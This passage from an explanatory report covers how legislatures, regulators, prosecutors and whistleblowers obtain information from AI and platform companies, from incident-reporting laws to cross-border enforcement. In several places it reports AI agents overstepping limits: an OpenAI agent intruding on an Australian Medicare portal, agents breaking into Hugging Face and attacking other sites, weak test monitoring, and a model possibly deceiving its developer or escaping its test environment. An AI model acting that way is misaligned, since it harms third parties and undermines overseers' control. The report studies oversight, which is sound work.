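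Attorneys general also send non-binding letters. In December 2025, about forty of them wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbots that flattered users or encouraged their delusions, and asked the companies to accept independent audits. The companies could decline, but each signatory could follow up with a binding demand.

Florida moved fastest against OpenAI. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of ChatGPT's role in a fatal 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Later that month he opened a criminal inquiry and subpoenaed OpenAI for its policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others. Florida filed a civil suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially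 for children, when it was not.

It is hard to tell how much the states' investigative powers contributed to these suits, because states usually keep their demands confidential and allegations like these can also draw on families, police records, journalists and private lawsuits. Florida filed its civil suit two months after its investigation began, which left OpenAI little time to search for and hand over internal files. The suits may reveal more, since each state can now ask a court to order OpenAI to produce evidence and its employees to testify. But the suits concern what ChatGPT said to its users, so a judge could refuse requests about unreleased models or hacking tests as irrelevant.

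The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a different kind of influence over OpenAI. The company began as a Delaware charity with its headquarters in California, and both states supervise charitable assets. It therefore needed their consent to restructure its business, or at least their agreement not to sue, which allowed them to ask detailed questions. After more than a year of inquiries, both let the restructuring proceed in October 2025 on conditions that included keeping a safety committee of the non-profit's board in charge of OpenAI's safety decisions. Few other developers have given a state a similar opportunity to question them.

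### Reports that developers must file

The powers described so far all depend on an official knowing enough to ask. California and New York have tried to fix this by making frontier developers report certain facts without being asked. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The strictest duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

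| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
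| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. Normally every three months, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This duty covers models that the company has not released and may never release. The state receives only a summary of what the developer chose to assess, and the summary, like the incident reports, is exempt from California's public records law. Both state laws also protect whistleblowers or build on existing protections, and California's includes specific rules for AI developers.

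How useful these duties are depends on the definition of an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer also counts, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare intrusion injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the intrusion in California. It could make the same argument about the break-in at Hugging Face, unless the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

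A broader definition might have let the Australian government learn of the Medicare intrusion sooner. Counted from OpenAI's own record of the intrusion, a 15-day reporting deadline would have passed by 27 August and a 72-hour deadline by 15 August, at least two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 does not require that office to warn a foreign government when a model has entered its website.

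A report can also start an investigation. Once California's attorney general learns of an incident, the office can use its ordinary powers to subpoena records about it. A developer that hides an incident risks a penalty, but $1 million is a small sum for a company of this size, and the risk to its reputation probably deters it more.

### The federal reporting order of 2023

The federal government once imposed a broader duty of this kind. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. One section lets the government demand information about the country's industrial capacity. The order applied it to companies training, or planning to train, models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, the security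 of their models' weights and the results of their safety tests. The order also covered companies with very large computing clusters.

The first reports were due in January 2024, and the White House said companies had filed them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

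A president could end the order easily because Congress had not passed a law to back it. Republicans had promised to repeal it, saying it held back innovation. Some lawyers also doubted that a statute about military supplies allowed the government to monitor commercial software. Defenders could answer that a model able to help with cyberattacks matters to national defence, and that the order required only information. No court settled the question before the order ended. While it was in force, the government obtained test results before release from every company above the threshold, which the FTC has never had a standing power to do.

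### Demands that punish critics

Regulators and attorneys general, like Jim Jordan's House committee, face accusations that they use demands for information to punish organisations whose views they dislike. Both leading recent cases involve Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media.

In November 2023 Media Matters reported that advertisements for major brands had appeared next to pro-Nazi posts on X, Elon Musk's social media platform. Within days Paxton announced that he was investigating the group for possible fraud, in a statement that referred to "radical left-wing organizations". He then demanded a wide range of internal records, including some about its funding and its communications about the article. Media Matters sued him for retaliation. A federal judge in Washington blocked the demand in April 2024, and the DC Circuit upheld that decision in May 2025.

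The FTC sent its own demand that same month to find out whether advertisers and groups like Media Matters had illegally coordinated boycotts of platforms. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand after finding that it was probably retaliation for the 2023 article. She relied partly on hostile remarks about Media Matters by people who had since become senior officials at the FTC. The FTC appealed, and the appeals court declined to suspend her order during the appeal. Both injunctions appear to remain in force.

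Paxton replied that he was enforcing a law against deception, and that criticising a company does not make a publisher immune from such laws. The FTC pointed out that it had sent similar demands to other groups, and that a boycott agreed among competitors can break antitrust law whatever its political aim. Both also argued that Media Matters had sued too early. Neither demand carried a penalty until a court enforced it, so in their view Media Matters could have raised its objections then. If every recipient could sue before enforcement, a company with something to hide could delay any investigation by calling it political.

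The Supreme Court took up that last argument in a case from New Jersey. In 2023 the state's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a Christian organisation that counsels pregnant women against abortion. He was investigating whether it had misled donors and clients about its services, and he wanted the names of many of its donors. First Choice sued in federal court, but the lower courts ruled that it had to wait for the state courts to enforce the subpoena. In April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a demand for donors' names can itself discourage people from supporting a group, and that this is enough of an injury to bring a federal case. The Court let First Choice's suit go ahead but did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

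These decisions let the recipient of a regulator's demand sue first, an option *Eastland* mostly denies to the recipient of a congressional subpoena. They help some recipients more than others. First Choice was protecting its supporters' right to associate, and Media Matters could show that its journalism had provoked the demands. A frontier developer resisting a demand for test logs would have neither argument unless the officials' own conduct gave it one.

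In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to complain that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He asked for internal records on how the companies' chatbots choose their answers, and said he was protecting consumers from misleading claims of neutrality. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and a binding demand on that basis would have invited a First Amendment challenge. If the same office later demanded records of a dangerous test, the developer's lawyers could cite the letter as evidence of the office's motives. The developer would probably lose, but a judge might suspend the demand for months while deciding.

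## Where national borders stop an investigation

A legislature can write a law that covers companies anywhere, but officials can usually enforce it only on their own territory. When a company defies a foreign regulator, three questions are easy to confuse: whether the law covers the company, whether the regulator has validly delivered its order, and whether anyone can collect the penalty. A regulator can be right about the law and deliver its order properly, yet still fail to obtain the documents or collect the penalty.

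Each state decides which companies its laws cover. Britain's Online Safety Act, like the EU's AI Act, covers foreign companies. It applies to a website with a significant number of British users, wherever the site is run from. A state's own courts will normally apply such a law as written, even if the company's home government objects.

Delivering the order, which lawyers call service, is harder because one state's officials cannot use their powers inside another without its consent. Treaties provide formal channels for sending legal papers abroad, but these are slow, so many statutes let a regulator use post or email instead. The recipient can then argue that an email is not valid service.

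Collecting a penalty abroad is even harder, because courts in most countries, including the United States, traditionally refuse to enforce another state's fines. A regulator therefore needs some leverage over the company within the regulator's own country.

### What gives a state a hold over a foreign company

| What the state can reach | What the state can do | What the company can do about it |
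|---|---|---|
| A local subsidiary | Serve orders on it, demand its records and fine it | Keep important records with the parent company |
| Local staff | Question them and, in some countries, detain them | Employ only sales and policy staff, or close the office |
| Money or property | Seize it to pay a fine | Hold little in the country |
| Access to the market | Restrict or block the product | Leave |
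| A visiting executive | Hand over a summons or make an arrest | Tell the executive to stay away |

A law can also require a company to have a local presence. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, most developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation and must give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office therefore knows where to send an order, but the representative is unlikely to have the developer's incident logs or internal emails.

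Local staff can also be of limited help to an investigation. A subsidiary is legally separate from its parent, and a court can normally make it hand over only the records it controls. An employee in London may be able to open a file on the parent's servers in California but have no authority to give it to anyone. The employee must answer questions truthfully but may not know the answers.

In March 2016, Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice-president for Latin America, on a court's orders because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not produced messages the court wanted for a drug investigation. Dzodan did not run WhatsApp, and WhatsApp said it did not have the messages. Another judge released him the next day. Arresting an employee puts pressure on the parent company, but it is unfair to someone who cannot comply, and it gives companies a reason to keep staff out of the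 country.

Elon Musk's platform X refused orders from a Brazilian Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, to block certain user accounts. X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 after he threatened to arrest its legal representative. Moraes then made internet providers block X, and he froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to help pay X's fines. Critics objected that Starlink was a different company. By October X had blocked the user accounts, appointed a new representative and paid about 28.6 million reais (roughly $5 million), and Moraes let it return. X could easily close its office, but it did not want to lose its Brazilian users.

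### The Twitter notice and X Corp

In Australia, X argued that the regulator's order was addressed to a company that no longer existed. On 22 February 2023 the eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, ordered Twitter, Inc. to answer 31 questions by 29 March about how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. On 15 March Twitter merged into another of Musk's companies, X Corp. eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* says that Twitter was a Delaware company and X Corp a Nevada one.

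X Corp sent a report on the day of the deadline but skipped some questions and only partly answered others. It supplied the missing information on 5 May, after the commissioner complained. In October the commissioner fined it A$610,500. Instead of paying, X Corp asked the Federal Court to declare that it had not been required to answer a notice addressed to Twitter.

Wheelahan (2024), in *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner*, used foreign law to determine X Corp's relationship to Twitter, and ruled in October 2024 that X Corp had to answer. X Corp's appeal failed on 31 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Court issued ruling dismissing X Corp's appeal challenging an infringement notice*. X Corp then admitted breaking the law and agreed on a penalty with the commissioner. On 21 May 2026, Wheelahan (2026), in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, approved a penalty of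 A$650,000, close to the maximum of A$687,500, and a further A$100,000 towards the commissioner's legal costs.

The commissioner had the missing answers 37 days after the deadline, but it took another three years to establish that X Corp had been obliged to provide them. Apart from its own lawyers' fees, the litigation cost X Corp only A$139,500 more than paying the original fine would have. It is doubtful that the penalty was large enough to be more than a cost of doing business for a company of X's size, though Wheelahan thought it was.

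The ruling on the merger matters more than the money because, if X Corp had won, a company could have avoided an information demand by reorganising before the deadline. AI companies reorganise often, and X Corp merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, in March 2025.

Wheelahan also ordered that X Corp's answers stay confidential, because they described systems for detecting abuse material and could help offenders evade detection. An AI developer could make the same argument to keep answers about its safeguards from the public, but the regulator would still see them.

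### Ofcom and 4chan

The American message board 4chan had much less to lose than X. It told a US court that it had no presence, infrastructure or operations abroad. On 14 April 2025 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, ordered 4chan to produce its written assessment of the risk that users would find illegal material on the site. Ofcom later demanded figures for its worldwide revenue. 4chan supplied neither, and its lawyers argued that Ofcom should have used a treaty channel instead of emailing its demands.

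Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) reports that Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 on 13 October 2025 for ignoring the two demands, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, most of it for not checking users' ages before showing them pornography, and set daily penalties of up to £800 until 1 June. If 4chan met none of Ofcom's requirements, the penalties total £594,000.

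4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. Covington's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025) explains that they asked the court to declare that Ofcom could not enforce the UK's Online Safety Act against them. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. Curcio's *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that he ruled Ofcom immune from the suit as an arm of a foreign government. An exception for commercial activity did not apply because Ofcom had acted as a regulator. The judge did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment.

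*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), by 4chan's lawyer, quotes Contreras as adding that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. These remarks do not bind a later court, but they follow the traditional rule. So although 4chan failed to stop Ofcom, it probably doesn't have to pay.

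On 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would eventually have to accept that it could not recover the money. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) cites a report of her evidence that companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued under the Act since March 2025. Of the sites that had not paid, four had blocked British visitors and three were still running unchanged.

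Byrne and others called this an admission of defeat, which is fair for 4chan but too broad for the Act as a whole. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that the aim was to change companies' behaviour, and gave X as an example (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). Meta, X and TikTok went to court to challenge Ofcom's demands for content moderation data as too burdensome, and lost, according to Law360 UK's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. Companies with British staff and advertisers have good reason to argue with Ofcom in court rather than ignore it.

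Ofcom can also ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with it. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom said it cannot get such an order merely because a company has not paid a fine, and asked for the law to allow this (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Blocking might persuade a company to pay, but if the company accepts being blocked, Ofcom still won't have the documents it asked for.

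### The French investigation of X

Paris prosecutors could do more than Ofcom because X has an office in the city. They began investigating in January 2025 after complaints that someone had manipulated X's recommendation algorithm. In July, X said it had refused the authorities' request for the algorithm and for real-time data about all users' posts, according to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026). The investigation later grew to include Holocaust denial by the chatbot Grok and sexual images it had made of real people, including children. The Star's *Factbox-Why are French prosecutors investigating Elon Musk's X?* (2026) adds that X had failed to give investigators basic subscriber information in several hate-speech cases.

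On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris office. According to the French law firm DDG, they were looking for technical information about X's algorithms, material on Grok and internal documents about how the company makes decisions. Prosecutors do not appear to have said what the investigators found. Investigators can search an office without the company's cooperation, but they can find only what is on the premises or what they can open from there, and most of the people who built Grok work in the United States.

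Prosecutors also asked Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to come to Paris for interviews on 20 April. Attendance was voluntary, as Bernama's *France Opens Judicial Probe Into Musk and X After Interview No-Show* (2026) notes, although news reports called the request a summons. Neither of them attended. Global News reported that other X employees were due to give evidence as witnesses that week.

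France had also asked the US Justice Department for help. The department refused in a letter dated 17 April, three days before the interviews. It wrote that France was using criminal law to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas", contrary to the First Amendment (Sultan, 2026, *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk's X*). The prosecutors said they had no knowledge of the letter and stressed their independence (CP24, 2026, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*).

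The free-speech objection has some force against a prosecution over how an algorithm ranks political posts, but much less against one over sexual images of children, which are illegal in the United States too.

On 7 May Beccuau (2026), the chief Paris prosecutor, announced that investigating judges would take over the case. She asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a stage before any trial, and to issue warrants if they did not appear. A warrant would have the same effect as placing them under formal investigation in person, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

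The judges do not appear to have done this yet. In late August, Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. If the judges issued an arrest warrant, France would need American help to extradite him, which it is unlikely to get. But a warrant could make travel anywhere in the EU risky for him, because member states normally carry out one another's arrest warrants.

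The case of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, was different because he came to France. Police arrested him at an airport near Paris in August 2024, and he has been under investigation since, according to Brussels Signal (2026). Judges initially forbade him to leave the country. A month after the arrest, he announced that Telegram would respond to valid legal requests by giving authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules. Durov said little had changed, since Telegram already did this in many countries, but the timing suggests the arrest had some effect.

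### American witnesses abroad

A US federal court can subpoena an American citizen or resident who is in another country to testify or produce documents, under Section 1783 of Title 28 of the US Code. The court must find that the evidence is "necessary in the interest of justice". In a civil case, it must also find that it cannot get usable testimony in another way. If the witness refuses, the court can impose a fine of up to $100,000 and seize the witness's property in the United States to pay it.

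The Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of the law in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). Harry Blackmer, an oil executive, had moved to France, and prosecutors wanted him as a witness in a corruption case. An American consul handed him two subpoenas, and he ignored both. A court in Washington fined him $30,000 for each and seized some of his property to cover the fines. The Supreme Court held that a citizen abroad still owes duties to the United States, including the duty to testify. It saw no intrusion on France, because the consul had only delivered a notice and the United States enforced the penalty at home.

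Congress probably can't use section 1783 directly. The statute gives the power to courts, and no court appears to have used it on behalf of a congressional committee. The Senate might ask a judge to do so in a civil enforcement case, but the judge could well rule that the statute covers only court proceedings. *Blackmer* suggests that Congress could constitutionally extend the power to its own committees.

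Such a law would be of limited use against frontier developers, since most of their executives live in the United States, where an ordinary subpoena can reach them. It would matter if an executive or engineer who was an American citizen moved abroad to avoid testifying. It would not apply to a British citizen at Google DeepMind in London, although a committee could still demand DeepMind's records from its American parent.

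Congress faces the same gap when it wants to question foreign regulators. In November 2025 Jim Jordan of the House Judiciary Committee asked Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, for an interview about her orders to American platforms. She was born in the United States, so a law like section 1783 might have covered her as a citizen, but she could have claimed immunity as a foreign official.

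### Records held in another country

Documents are easier to reach than witnesses, because an American court with jurisdiction over a company can usually order it to produce records it controls in any country. A foreign law against disclosure is not an automatic defence. In a 1987 case about a French aircraft maker, the Supreme Court held that American courts could order evidence from France despite such a law, though judges should consider the other country's interests.

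One large exception came from a dispute over email. In December 2013, American investigators in a drug case obtained a warrant for a customer's Microsoft account. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but not the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that the government should ask Ireland for them. In 2016 an appeals court sided with Microsoft because Congress had not said that such warrants applied abroad.

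The government took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard it in February 2018. In March Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud companies to hand over customer data under their control wherever they store it. The government obtained a new warrant, and the Court dismissed the case in April because nothing remained to decide.

The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements under which foreign police can send orders directly to American companies. The agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. Both cover serious crimes, but a British or Australian order cannot target an American or anyone in the United States. British police could therefore order OpenAI to hand over the ChatGPT history of a suspect in Leeds, but not the messages of an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco.

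The CLOUD Act deals with data that a company holds for its customers, so it does not reach every record held overseas. A developer's logs of its own tests are its own business records. A congressional committee would not need the Act to subpoena them, even if they were on a rented server in Dublin, because the developer would still control them. A foreign parliament could not use the Act at all.

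### Requests from one state to another

Courts and prosecutors can formally request evidence from abroad. A court can send a letter of request, which asks a foreign court to question a witness or obtain a document. The main treaty on these letters, the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, covers requests from judicial authorities in civil and commercial cases. Prosecutors use mutual legal assistance treaties, under which each government obtains evidence for the other's criminal cases. Requests under these treaties can take many months, and the other government can refuse them, as France found.

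Neither channel is open to a parliamentary committee, because a committee isn't a court and isn't prosecuting anyone. Section 1782 of Title 28 of the US Code is more flexible, and lets a federal court order someone to provide evidence for a foreign "tribunal". In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the term included the European Commission when it was deciding a competition complaint. The AI Office might make a similar argument, since the Commission also decides whether a developer has broken the AI Act. But judges can refuse such requests, as the lower court eventually did in *Intel*. An American judge would also probably not regard a committee writing a report as a tribunal.

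A committee can still hold hearings abroad. The British culture committee held one in Washington in February 2018, and Facebook, Google and Twitter sent witnesses even though the committee could not compel them to attend.

A criminal hacking investigation is probably a foreign state's best legal route to an American developer's records. Hacking is a crime in both Australia and the United States, and the two countries have a mutual assistance treaty. If Australian police asked for OpenAI's logs of the Medicare intrusion, the Justice Department would find it hard to describe the request as an attack on free speech. The department might still refuse or take a year to answer. The police would also first need grounds to suspect a crime, which are hard to establish if nobody intended the agent to break in.

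### American retaliation

A state that uses its powers against American technology companies may also face pressure from the US government. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials whom the administration accuses of censoring Americans. In December the State Department barred five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms. The other four worked for organisations that campaign against online hate and falsehoods.

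The administration has also used economic pressure. In July 2025 it imposed financial sanctions on Moraes, the Brazilian judge, citing his orders to silence critics and his role in the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. It lifted them in December. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. In August he threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies.

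Some members of Congress want to let American companies retaliate against foreign regulators in court. Two bills, the GRANITE Act (before both chambers) and the HOMEFRONT Act (in the House), would remove foreign regulators' immunity in cases like 4chan's, according to Byrne. Ofcom could then have to defend its orders in an American court, and other countries might remove American regulators' immunity in return. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January.

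The threats have had mixed results. Canada gave up its tax, but the EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 under its platform law, partly for withholding data from researchers, and sent its first information requests to AI developers in August 2026. France continued its investigation of X after the Justice Department refused to help. These cases may make the threats look weaker than they are, because a regulator that decides not to send a demand rarely announces it.

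American objections are strongest when a foreign regulator punishes a company for speech that is legal in the United States, and the company does nothing abroad except run a public website. They are weaker when a regulator asks a developer what its agent did inside a government computer. Foreign governments would have a stronger case if they kept questions about AI incidents separate from disputes over online speech, although a US administration that sees both as attacks on American industry may not accept the distinction.

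### American and Chinese developers

Most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in the United States. American authorities can therefore compel evidence that other governments can usually only request, even though the models are used around the world. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, since both British and American authorities can send it orders.

Among the other jurisdictions, the EU has the most influence because its market is large, but excluding a product does not remove every risk. OpenAI's agent reached the Medicare portal over the internet, and could have done so even if the company had never sold anything in Australia. A country that blocks a developer's products would remain exposed to such incidents and would lose much of its leverage to investigate them.

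Foreign governments know less about what happens inside Chinese developers, although they can often test the models. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can run them without asking permission. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on leading American models. Such tests do not show what happened during training, or what the company found but did not publish.

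Chinese law makes those internal records hard to obtain. Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese government's approval. A DeepSeek manager who fully complied with a foreign order without that approval could break Chinese law.

DeepSeek has responded differently to regulators in different countries. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority gave it 20 days to explain what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and on 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app from February to April and cooperated with the privacy regulator, which found that it had sent users' prompts to a company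 in Beijing without their consent. The regulator could not have discovered these transfers by testing the model, though the finding concerned the handling of users' data rather than dangerous abilities.

The United States can also apply pressure through access to its banks. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korea's finances. Two had branches in the United States, and the third had only accounts at American banks. The banks argued that they should not have to break Chinese law and that the United States should use its mutual assistance treaty with China. But the court found that China had rarely provided such records through the treaty. A Chinese AI developer that needs customers or banking in the United States would face the same pressure, while one that only publishes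 its models online would have little to lose by refusing.

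## How whistleblowers supply what investigators cannot ask for

Even an investigator with strong powers has to know what to ask for, because a very broad demand can lead to months of negotiation. An insider can say which meeting mattered, who attended and what the memo was called. People who pass on such information about wrongdoing or danger are whistleblowers, and their report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids retaliation against them.

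### From a warning to a formal demand

The best AI example so far concerns the Hugging Face break-in. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported the exchange, and 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas cited it in a letter to Sam Altman on 29 October, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

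Casar had already written to OpenAI once, and by October he could point out that the company had not mentioned the warnings in its reply of 31 August. The warnings also look well founded. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI said that its new monitoring systems flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the July events through them. OpenAI built those monitors knowing what had gone wrong, so the replay probably overstates how well they would have worked, but it suggests that better monitoring could have given staff time to act.

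The October letter asked for answers by 13 November. It had no legal force, but a Democratic chair could turn it into a subpoena in January. The subpoena could ask for the two employees' warnings, the executives' replies and any record of the decision to go on testing. OpenAI could find those documents quickly and would have trouble arguing that the request was too broad.

Without such detail, legislators can ask only general questions. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three supporters of AI whistleblowers, cites a complaint that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about other incidents. In September the public learned that the company's agents had also attacked a German-language wiki and websites of US government agencies.

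A disclosure made directly to an authority takes a similar course. The employee typically tells a manager first, then consults a lawyer, then reports to an official with power over the subject. The official checks what they can and orders the company to produce the originals. The order matters even if the employee has kept copies, since the company can dispute a copy, and the surrounding correspondence may change its meaning. A careful investigator also asks for more than the tip describes, because the company might be able to identify the employee from a demand for a single obscure memo.

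### What can stop a disclosure

Most people at a frontier developer have signed a confidentiality agreement. American courts generally will not enforce these agreements to stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities, but few engineers know where that exception ends, and a letter from the company's lawyers may be enough to silence them. Some companies also ask departing staff to promise not to disparage the company, which goes further because it covers opinions and publicly known facts.

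Pay is another obstacle. AI researchers receive much of their pay as shares or options that they earn over several years, a process called vesting, and anyone who leaves early forfeits what has not vested. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell without the company's help. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, left two months before his options would have vested, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Most people would find it easier to wait the two months, and another upcoming vesting date might then give them a reason to keep waiting.

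Foreign researchers who are fired for whistleblowing can lose their right to stay in the United States as well as money. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. A retaliation lawsuit takes far longer, so the researcher could have to leave before winning it.

Trade-secret law is a subtler problem. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A log showing how a model got out of its test environment may well be a trade secret. If the escape broke no law, the immunity might not apply, and it does not cover giving the log to a journalist or an outside safety group.

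### Which reports the law protects

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Private-sector workers depend on statutes for particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's also covers reports of danger. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body. They find it unclear whether any law would have protected that person.

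The table compares the rules that come closest to filling this gap. The last of them is only a bill.

| Rule or channel | Who it covers | What they can report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague able to investigate | The employee can sue, and a court can order the retaliation to stop and award legal fees |
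| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, including former ones, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, a national authority or an EU body; the public in limited cases | Remedies under national law; the employer must prove that it did not retaliate |
| The AI Office's reporting channel | People who work with or for a developer, anonymously if they wish | Breaches of the AI Act | The AI Office | None of its own |
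| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The SEC can penalise a company that obstructs a report |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | People who work for AI companies | Breaches of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Federal authorities, Congress or a manager | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

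SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. An engineer who saw that OpenAI's tests were badly monitored would have struggled to show a danger on that scale. A recruiter or an accountant with the same evidence would not qualify for the special protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

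An employee can also report a breach of SB 53 itself, so "illusion" seems too strong. The law requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published. If the company commits to monitoring in that framework and then runs a test without it, the employee can report this without proving that anyone might have died. An older California statute protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law, which would help the recruiter. SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

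European law covers more people and, in practice, more dangers. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The Directive covers only breaches, but because the Act imposes duties on systemic risk, conduct that is legal in America may still breach European law. Whistleblowers need only reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, and the Directive protects them from claims for breach of confidence if the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

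Most of the people who train frontier models work in the United States, however, and a court in Dublin or Paris could do little for an engineer fired in San Francisco. Anonymity may protect such an engineer better. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an encrypted channel through which staff can send documents and officials can ask follow-up questions without learning the sender's name. A tip could give the office enough detail to demand specific information under Article 91, though the Act's research exemption might still protect an unreleased prototype.

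Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, is the strongest American rule against gagging agreements. It forbids anyone to stop or hinder a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied it to both private and listed companies. In January 2024 JPMorgan agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that discouraged clients from contacting the regulator on their own initiative. The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million.

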